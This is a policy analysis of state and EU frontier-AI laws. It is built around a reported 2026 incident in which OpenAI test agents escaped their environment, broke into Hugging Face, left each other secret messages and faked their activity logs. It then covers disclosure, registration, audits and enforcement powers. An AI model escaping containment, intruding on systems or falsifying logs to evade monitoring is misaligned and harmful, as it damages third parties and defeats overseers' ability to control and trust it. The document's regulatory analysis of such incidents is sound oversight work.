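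In July 2026, AI agents built on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

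The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Published accounts of the breach describe compromised computer systems, but no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale.

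Deception of the developer is the only category of reportable incident that requires no physical harm. A developer must report a frontier model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents may have come close to this. METR, the evaluation organisation, found that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. They were in an evaluation at the time, but it tested cybersecurity skill, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI designed it to make them deceive the company. Whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. The emergency office's reading is defensible, but the law's wording did not require it.

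A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but Gluck finds that the two laws define an incident the same way. The deadline also runs only from when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and from outside investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Their report was still valuable, and SB 53 would not have produced anything like it. But OpenAI set the limits of an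 investigation into itself, and a supervisor with its own powers would not have had to accept those limits.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for incident reports when it passed. Outsiders can't easily check compliance because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The absence of public reports could mean that no qualifying incidents have occurred, or that developers have interpreted the definition narrowly.

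Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He wrote the bill and has an interest in its reputation, but it did require annual audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment beforehand. An audit could also have missed them, especially if the company changed the environment between audits.

In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Since OpenAI is asking for new duties,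 it is probably not about to leave California over the existing ones. However, it asked for a duty to do its own monitoring, which would limit its independence far less than state inspections would.

### The state sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had secured OpenAI's commitment on its headquarters, opened a formal investigation into the breach. He served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The case is the first of its kind brought by an American state, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*.

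The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its title page, both much older than frontier AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI violated it by misleading customers and the public, promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The second is public nuisance law, which in California covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and ordinary internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety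 Failures*.

The unfair competition claim suggests how disclosure can constrain companies somewhat, even without inspectors. If a company publishes safety promises, the state can compare them with its conduct and sue if they differ. Companies can respond by promising less or making vaguer promises, which is one reason SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

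80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court instead found that the company had misled a million users and counted each of them, the same formula would give $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because it would affect future work.

In the complaint, California also alleges that OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports Bonta's claim that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions.

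OpenAI disputes this. According to TRT Haber, the company says it has been transparent with the attorney general and has responded to his requests. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His complaint about being singled out has some basis, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents involving their own models. However, it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people.

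No court has yet ruled on either of the state's claims. The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents in testing, not a count of cyberattacks on other companies.

Even if the state wins, a lawsuit is a slow way to learn what happens inside a developer. Bonta began asking formal questions only after the breach was public, and by his account the answers were poor. Now that he has sued, he can seek documents and testimony with a judge's help, but this amounts to inspecting one company over one set of events. An authority with continuing powers could have asked about the test environment before anything escaped from it, although it would have needed staff who knew what to ask.

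California brought the case despite having a lot to lose if AI companies left. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Lecher quotes Bonta as saying that such tools have "enormous potential" but that companies must develop them safely. Moving would not help OpenAI much in this case, since a company cannot escape liability for past conduct by relocating.

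### How far a state can compel disclosure

Disclosure duties can also be challenged under the US Constitution. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court at the end of December 2025, just before the first deadline. The company argued that the law was too vague, would take its trade secrets without compensation in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and would force it to speak in breach of the First. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, but did not decide whether it is constitutional.

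American courts usually allow governments to compel companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but they are much more suspicious of laws that make a company express a view on a disputed subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with X, Musk's social media company, in its challenge to parts of a state law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

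SB 53 requires developers to disclose both plain facts, such as a model's release date, and things closer to opinion, such as their assessment of catastrophic risk. The state can argue that it only asks developers to report what they have already assessed and doesn't dictate their conclusions. A law that required developers to describe their models as dangerous would be much harder to defend.

Confidential reporting partly addresses objections about trade secrets. SB 53 allows redactions in public documents and keeps the internal-use summaries out of public records, so a developer would struggle to argue that the state had destroyed a secret by publishing it. Registration might strengthen the state's position further. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a company could not claim a taking if it submitted its secrets in exchange for permission to sell, knowing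 that the regulator might disclose them. A state that grants something in return for information can use the same reasoning, although the case concerned a federal scheme and would not help the state against a compelled-speech objection.

### Auditors, state standards and shutdown orders

California has begun to add some of the checking that SB 53 left out. Random Lengths News reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and that AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. California will therefore have a register of AI auditors but not of frontier developers. SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor, though a supply of credible auditors should make such a requirement easier to introduce later.

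On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, Newsom published recommendations that go much further. He had commissioned them in a September executive order, and the experts who advised on them included Gillian Hadfield, who also argues for a national register. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of developers, and independent bodies would test and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and develop verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

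These are recommendations, not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so their adoption depends largely on his successor and the legislature. If they adopted the whole package, California would move from disclosure to something close to supervision. Requiring an independent body to verify a model before its release would bring the system closer still to licensing.

The argument that disclosure gives developers little reason to leave would then no longer apply. Testing at every stage could delay a developer's work, and a cap on self-improvement could set the developer back further by restricting the research it relies on to keep up with rivals in other states. California could discourage companies from leaving by applying the rules to anyone who sells AI models to Californians. But self-improvement research involves no customers, so the state would have to tie the cap to sales of the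 developer's other models.

Location would matter even more for a shutdown order. If a company has its headquarters in San Francisco and its servers in Texas, a Californian court can still order its executives to turn off a dangerous model and punish them if they refuse. If the executives have also moved to Texas, California would have to enforce the order by threatening whatever the company still stood to lose in the state, which might take too long in an emergency.

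## New York's register and Illinois's audits

Unlike California, New York will keep a list of the large developers it regulates once its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement with a new state office. This registration falls well short of supervision, because the office has no power to inspect developers, demand their records or suspend their models. Illinois has copied the register and added an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

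### How New York's law changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Act in December 2025. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that she did so on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing the Act closer to California's SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

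The earlier version of the Act was tougher. Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* still reproduces part of it, including penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations and a provision letting the state seek court orders over some breaches. Davis Wright Tremaine's December summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also describes annual independent audits and a duty to let two state authorities see unredacted safety documents. The amending bill, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in January, repealed the old text and kept none of these provisions. Some later coverage still describes provisions that the final Act lacks. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), for example, reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

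Most of what remains, including the safety frameworks and transparency reports, closely follows California's law. The register is the main addition.

### What a large developer must file

The law calls the filing a "disclosure statement", but it is registration in the sense used here because a developer must have a current one to operate lawfully. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the current text of the statute, lists what the statement must contain. A large developer must give every name it does business under, the addresses of its main office and each New York office, and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns a stake of 5% or more or has owned one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner.

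All this describes the company. The statute doesn't require the developer to disclose which models it is training, where it trains them or which ones its employees already use. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could probably add such questions to the form. The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. If officials added questions about unreleased models, the developer would therefore have to update its answers whenever they changed materially, and New York would have a register of models as well as companies.

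The Department of Financial Services also charges large developers the full cost of administering the Act "in pro rata shares", though the statute doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff. If the department split that amount equally among five developers, each would pay about $2.1 million, which is small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

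The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so customers, journalists and competitors can check whether a company is missing. This helps only if they already suspect that the company is a large frontier developer. The Act gives the office no authority to ask cloud providers which customers are buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, so the office depends on developers to identify themselves.

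A developer that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, whereas even the smallest developer that counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day. The office can also collect whatever the developer owes, so refusing to file doesn't save the fee. The penalty is carelessly worded, because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A company contesting a fine might try to exploit this, but a court would probably read the phrase to mean a large developer's frontier model.

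The attorney general may be able to seek much more. If a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, she can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document. The developer could reply that the legislature set a separate daily fine for not filing one, but that fine applies "in addition to any other penalty". A state spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

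The Act bans operating without a statement, but it sets no safety standard for registering and doesn't let the office cancel a registration because a model is dangerous, so the ban doesn't amount to a licence.

### The office and its powers

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department also licenses crypto companies, but the RAISE Act doesn't give it the powers over AI developers that it has over licensed crypto companies. In September 2026 Hochul announced Marc Gilman as deputy director for the Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Gilman was previously the top lawyer at a technology compliance company. Other department staff were already working on the Act, and the state said more full-time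 hires would follow.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and told large developers to register by 1 January. The Paypers and Infobae name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but neither reports that any developer has registered, refused or sued.

From January, frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns facts that give it reason to believe so. A developer therefore can't wait to report until it finishes investigating. Members of the public can report incidents too. The definition of an incident and the 24-hour rule for imminent dangers are the same as California's.

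Large developers must also send DIGIT confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The department's guidance gives them 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a developer finished an assessment on 2 January, DIGIT might not see the summary until 30 April. A developer can propose a different schedule but needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state in writing.

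DIGIT can read these reports and pass them to the attorney general or other government bodies. Each year, starting in January 2028, it must publish an anonymized account of the incidents it has reviewed. The Act does not authorize DIGIT to enter a developer's offices, question employees, or require the test data behind a summary. The closest provision makes the contact people in the disclosure statement responsible for "receiving inquiries" from officials, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to answer.

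Nor, unlike SB 53, does it protect any employees who report problems, so they must rely on other laws.

A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Hochul opened it in November with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre could give the state technical skill that a small office lacks. It can test any model sold to the public, but the Act gives it no right to see a model that a developer uses only internally.

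The attorney general's office announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The Act lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that misses a report, makes a materially misleading statement or breaks its own framework, but it doesn't mention court orders requiring the company to change how it works. It preserves remedies under existing law, so New York could try to use older statutes, as California did against OpenAI.

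The penalties are somewhat more serious than California's because they rise after the first violation. To outweigh the $20 million gain in the earlier example of a hidden test result, California would need more than 20 violations at the maximum penalty. New York would need eight:

$1 million + 7 × $3 million = $22 million.

If the developer had a 50% chance of escaping detection, New York would need 15. A single concealed result probably wouldn't lead to that many.

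### What new rules could add

The Act authorises DIGIT to make rules, probably the office's most important power. Under section 1429 of the New York State Assembly bill, DIGIT may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks directly to the office.

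The list of examples is open-ended, so DIGIT could try to require much more, such as the test results behind each quarterly summary or a notice whenever a developer starts using a new model internally. It could also ask for a written account of what caused an incident and what the developer changed afterwards. Such rules would come close to a power to demand records. However, DIGIT would have to decide in advance what every developer must send, whereas a supervisor can ask one company for a particular file because something in its report looks wrong.

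Inspections or shutdown orders would be much harder to create by rule. The examples in section 1429 all concern information, and a developer could argue in court that a power over reporting does not let an office regulate operations. Hochul has said she may seek to extend the law. One possibility is to require a "kill switch", according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). She would probably need the legislature to pass such a requirement.

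New rules could also make the state's penalties less adequate. Requiring developers to hand over raw test results would give those with something to hide a much stronger reason to break the law, but only legislators can raise the $3 million limit.

### What a developer would have to give up

The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. To escape it, a San Francisco developer with no office in New York would first have to stop making its models available to customers in the state, whether directly or through a cloud company that resells access.

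It would also have to keep development out of the state. It could not train a model in a data centre near Buffalo, and it probably could not let an engineer work on the model from an apartment in Brooklyn, because the model would then be "developed" partly in New York. A company with hundreds of remote employees might find this hard to enforce.

The word "operating" is harder to interpret, because the Act doesn't define it. A model running on a server in New York presumably operates there. But suppose the developer sells access only to a software company in Texas, which builds the model into an app that New Yorkers use. The developer could claim that it deployed the model in Texas, where the model also runs. New York could answer that a model operates partly where people use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)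 explains that the Act doesn't treat companies that only build on other companies' models as frontier developers, so the app's maker would have no duty to file in the developer's place. A developer that let anyone download a model's weights could hardly prevent the model from operating in New York.

The exceptions would not help a commercial developer. They cover only academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York, and a public research consortium called Empire AI.

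Almost any large developer would lose more money by leaving the New York market than by complying with this law. In the staying condition, C is a few million dollars a year in fees plus the cost of paperwork, much of which the developer already prepares for California. L is the profit from every customer in New York. WTOP News reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. If so, a developer with $10 billion in annual American revenue would put about $4 billion of it at risk by leaving all three states. The estimate comes from people promoting the laws, but even a tenth of that $4 billion would far exceed the cost of registering.

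A developer may be able to avoid part of the law without losing customers, because the Act's scope depends on the model and not the company. Suppose the San Francisco developer registers because it sells one model in New York, but also trains a more capable model in Texas that only its Californian employees use. The second model isn't developed, deployed or operating in New York, so the developer could argue that its quarterly summaries needn't cover it. It couldn't argue this if its New York staff used the model. New York could have required any developer that sells there to report on all its models, but section 1425 appears to rule that out.

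### Illinois's register and audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act copies New York's disclosure statement almost word for word, so Illinois will also have a register.

| Provision | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that keeps the register | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
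| Register takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Renewal | Every two years, or sooner after a material change | Every year, or sooner after a material change |
| Public safety framework | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to DIGIT | Within 72 hours, to the agency and the attorney general |
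| Penalty for not registering | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Maximum for other listed violations by large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Unlike New York, Illinois limits only its registration duty to models that a developer builds, deploys or operates in the state. The text puts no such limit on the other duties. A large developer that sells one model in Illinois may therefore also have to report on the internal model in Texas, although it could argue in court that a model with no link to Illinois is outside the state's authority.

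Every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has maintained and followed a safety framework, published accurate transparency reports and sent the state its internal-use summaries. Incident reporting falls under another section of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the developer reported every incident. It would still look at how the developer handles incidents, which the framework must cover.

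The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious kinds of corruption, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, because the state doesn't approve auditors or limit how often a developer may change them.

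Auditors get much better access than either state's officials. A developer must show its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, without taking copies or notes. This protects secrets, but an auditor without notes may find it hard to compare thousands of test results or defend a critical finding later.

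Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, then gets such a score, leaves it out of its summary and releases the model anyway. An official who received only the summary would have no reason to suspect this. An auditor who asked for the original test records could find the score and report the broken promise. But if the developer had never run the test, the auditor might only be able to record that fact, because the law requires an audit of compliance, not a new evaluation of the model. A weak framework would also be easier to comply with, although the auditor can recommend improvements to the developer's policies.

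The auditor gives its report to the developer. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The two authorities can request access to the report, but only with redactions. The law doesn't give officials a right to the unredacted report, but it exempts any unredacted reports they have from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

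These limits matter most when an audit finds problems. The auditor has no duty to warn the state, and the developer initially decides what to redact. A redacted report should still reveal that the auditor found a material deviation, because the law requires a description of it. The attorney general could then investigate. Illinois also protects employees who report problems, but its special protections are as narrow as California's.

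Industry's main objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, who warned that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair for questions such as whether a safeguard is good enough, but less so for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or published a change to its framework within 30 days. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state's House of Representatives, argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. Lawmakers also moved the start of audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors more time to prepare.

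OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the House passed it 110–0. Their support suggests that neither sees registration and a private audit as a reason to leave a large state, though companies can back a law for many reasons, such as hoping it will become a national standard or burden smaller rivals more. Their support doesn't show how they would respond to state inspectors with power over their unreleased models.

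Private auditors can examine a developer that leaves the state more easily than state inspectors can. An Illinois official has no general authority to enter a laboratory in Texas or abroad, but a developer can admit an auditor wherever it keeps its records. Moving its staff or computers would therefore not end the duty to be audited or make the audit impossible. If the developer refused to hire an auditor, though, Illinois could seek only $1 million in penalties for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law gives the state no power to stop the developer's sales until it complies.

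## The European Union: duties that follow the customer

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can restrict a developer's sales as well as fine it, unlike Illinois. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to supervise developers by demanding documents, testing their models and requiring changes. These powers cover companies that sell models in Europe, even if they have no office, staff or computers there.

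### How the Act reaches a company with no European office

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the market is a "provider". Article 2, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A company can place a model on the market by offering it for download or by letting customers' software connect to it on the company's servers. A San Francisco developer that sells such a connection to a bank in Madrid is therefore a provider, and would still be one if it moved to Texas or Singapore.

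Selling through an intermediary doesn't remove the duties either. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer is still the provider if it supplies a model to a foreign software company whose product then reaches the EU market. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in Europe, the software company becomes the model's provider instead. Some company therefore has the duties in either case, but a software company that only rents access to a model would struggle to document how the developer trained it.

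The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. *Article 52*, the current notification rule, gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence.

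The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The list resembles New York's register, except that it names models rather than just companies and the Act doesn't make listing a condition of sale. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative once it learns about it. It may learn from its scientific panel or from businesses that build products on the model, which can report a provider through a European Commission complaints channel (2026).

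Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. California requires large developers to summarise whatever internal assessments they make, but the EU requires providers to do the testing, which partly addresses the problem of developers having nothing bad to report because they did not test.

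### What a representative can be held to

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that EU laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices also require a representative. The representative could be the developer's subsidiary in Dublin or a specialist firm that represents many clients.

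Article 54 requires the representative to verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations. The representative must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, any information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can also contact the representative instead of the provider. If a developer later left Europe, officials could therefore still have someone to contact and records to consult, although the Act has no rule on who keeps the records if the mandate ends early.

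If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must also end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Few other people outside the company have a legal duty to report the provider. But the provider chooses the representative, and a representative that sees only the finished documents is unlikely to notice that a test result is missing.

A provider's representative can be held to its own tasks, but Article 54 doesn't make it pay the provider's fines. The Act's fines for breaches of the model rules are aimed at providers. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, expressly lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable for the platform's breaches.

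A provider that has not appointed a representative breaks the law as soon as it places its model on the market, unless the model is free and open-source and does not present systemic risk. The Commission can require a provider in breach to comply with Article 54, fine it, or restrict the model. But these measures don't give officials anyone in Europe to deal with, so they have to pursue the company abroad.

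### What the Commission can do, and what a breach costs

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the provider or its representative must supply it. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, and it can request access to the source code. Much of this testing can happen remotely, so distance matters less than it would if examiners had to visit the developer's offices.

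The AI Office has no equivalent power to enter a developer's premises when it is investigating only a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the new Article 75a allows inspections and interviews for certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. This covers a chatbot but not the model behind it. Investigating the chatbot might let officials enter a European office and learn a good deal about the model, but EU law alone can't get them into a laboratory in San Francisco.

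After an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine. The article doesn't itself require internet companies to block a model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is

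3% × €20 billion = €600 million,

against California's cap of $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the main duties, but also for ignoring an information request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

In the earlier example, a developer gained 20 million, here in euros, by hiding a bad test result. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a maximum fine would deter a developer only if its turnover exceeded about €6.7 billion:

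0.1 × 3% × €6.7 billion ≈ €20 million.

A developer with €500 million in turnover would risk a fine of at most €15 million, which would not outweigh the gain even if detection were certain. The Commission must also show intent or negligence, and it bases the fine on the breach's gravity and duration, so many fines would fall well below the maximum. For the largest developers, though, the European penalty is high enough to matter, unlike the penalty for a single violation under any of the three state laws.

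### The first months of enforcement

According to the European Commission, the AI Office had spent the previous year in informal compliance talks with developers, which it still describes as its "first tool of choice". It then used its formal powers within the first month of having them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably better, because 29 August was a Saturday and his firm represents model providers.

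Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first went to some of the world's most advanced developers and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks, and covered how they were complying with copyright law.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about AI systems, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 doesn't let model providers decline, so a developer that refused to answer because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

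On 11 September, when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). It will need these environments to make effective use of its right to test models.

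The news site Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had also sent requests to Chinese firms. It said the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq reported that a group of 30 was asked about copyright and training data, so one account may have merged two sets of requests. The Commission didn't name the companies. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no fine or market restriction under these powers had been reported by early December. The Commission has been prompt to ask questions, but it isn't yet clear what happens when a developer refuses to answer.

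The European Commission says that providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. Some models on sale may therefore not yet have to meet the full set of duties.

### How the Code of Practice fits

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk but leaves most of the detail open. Independent experts supplied much of that detail in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

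OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign can design its own methods of complying, but it has to persuade the AI Office that they are good enough and can expect more questions.

The code gives the Commission something more precise to check than the Act does. Its safety chapter commits signatories to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. It also asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires that someone has been. A breach like the one at Hugging Face looks much more reportable under the code's wording, provided the model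 involved falls under the Act.

### Models that never reach a customer

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. This gap in coverage is fairly narrow if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, because the provider has to assess systemic risks over the model's whole life, including its development. A developer that keeps its best model to itself, or hasn't decided whether to sell it, has a much stronger argument that it owes the Commission nothing yet.

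Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and cites METR's estimate that developers' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. He calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but finds a plausible argument that it does.

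The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with other components such as an interface and tools. A company "puts into service" a system when it supplies it for its own use in the Union, and the definition does not require an outside customer. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a developer that gives engineers in its Dublin office an unreleased coding agent has put a system into service in the EU and placed the model inside it on the market, although no customer has seen that model.

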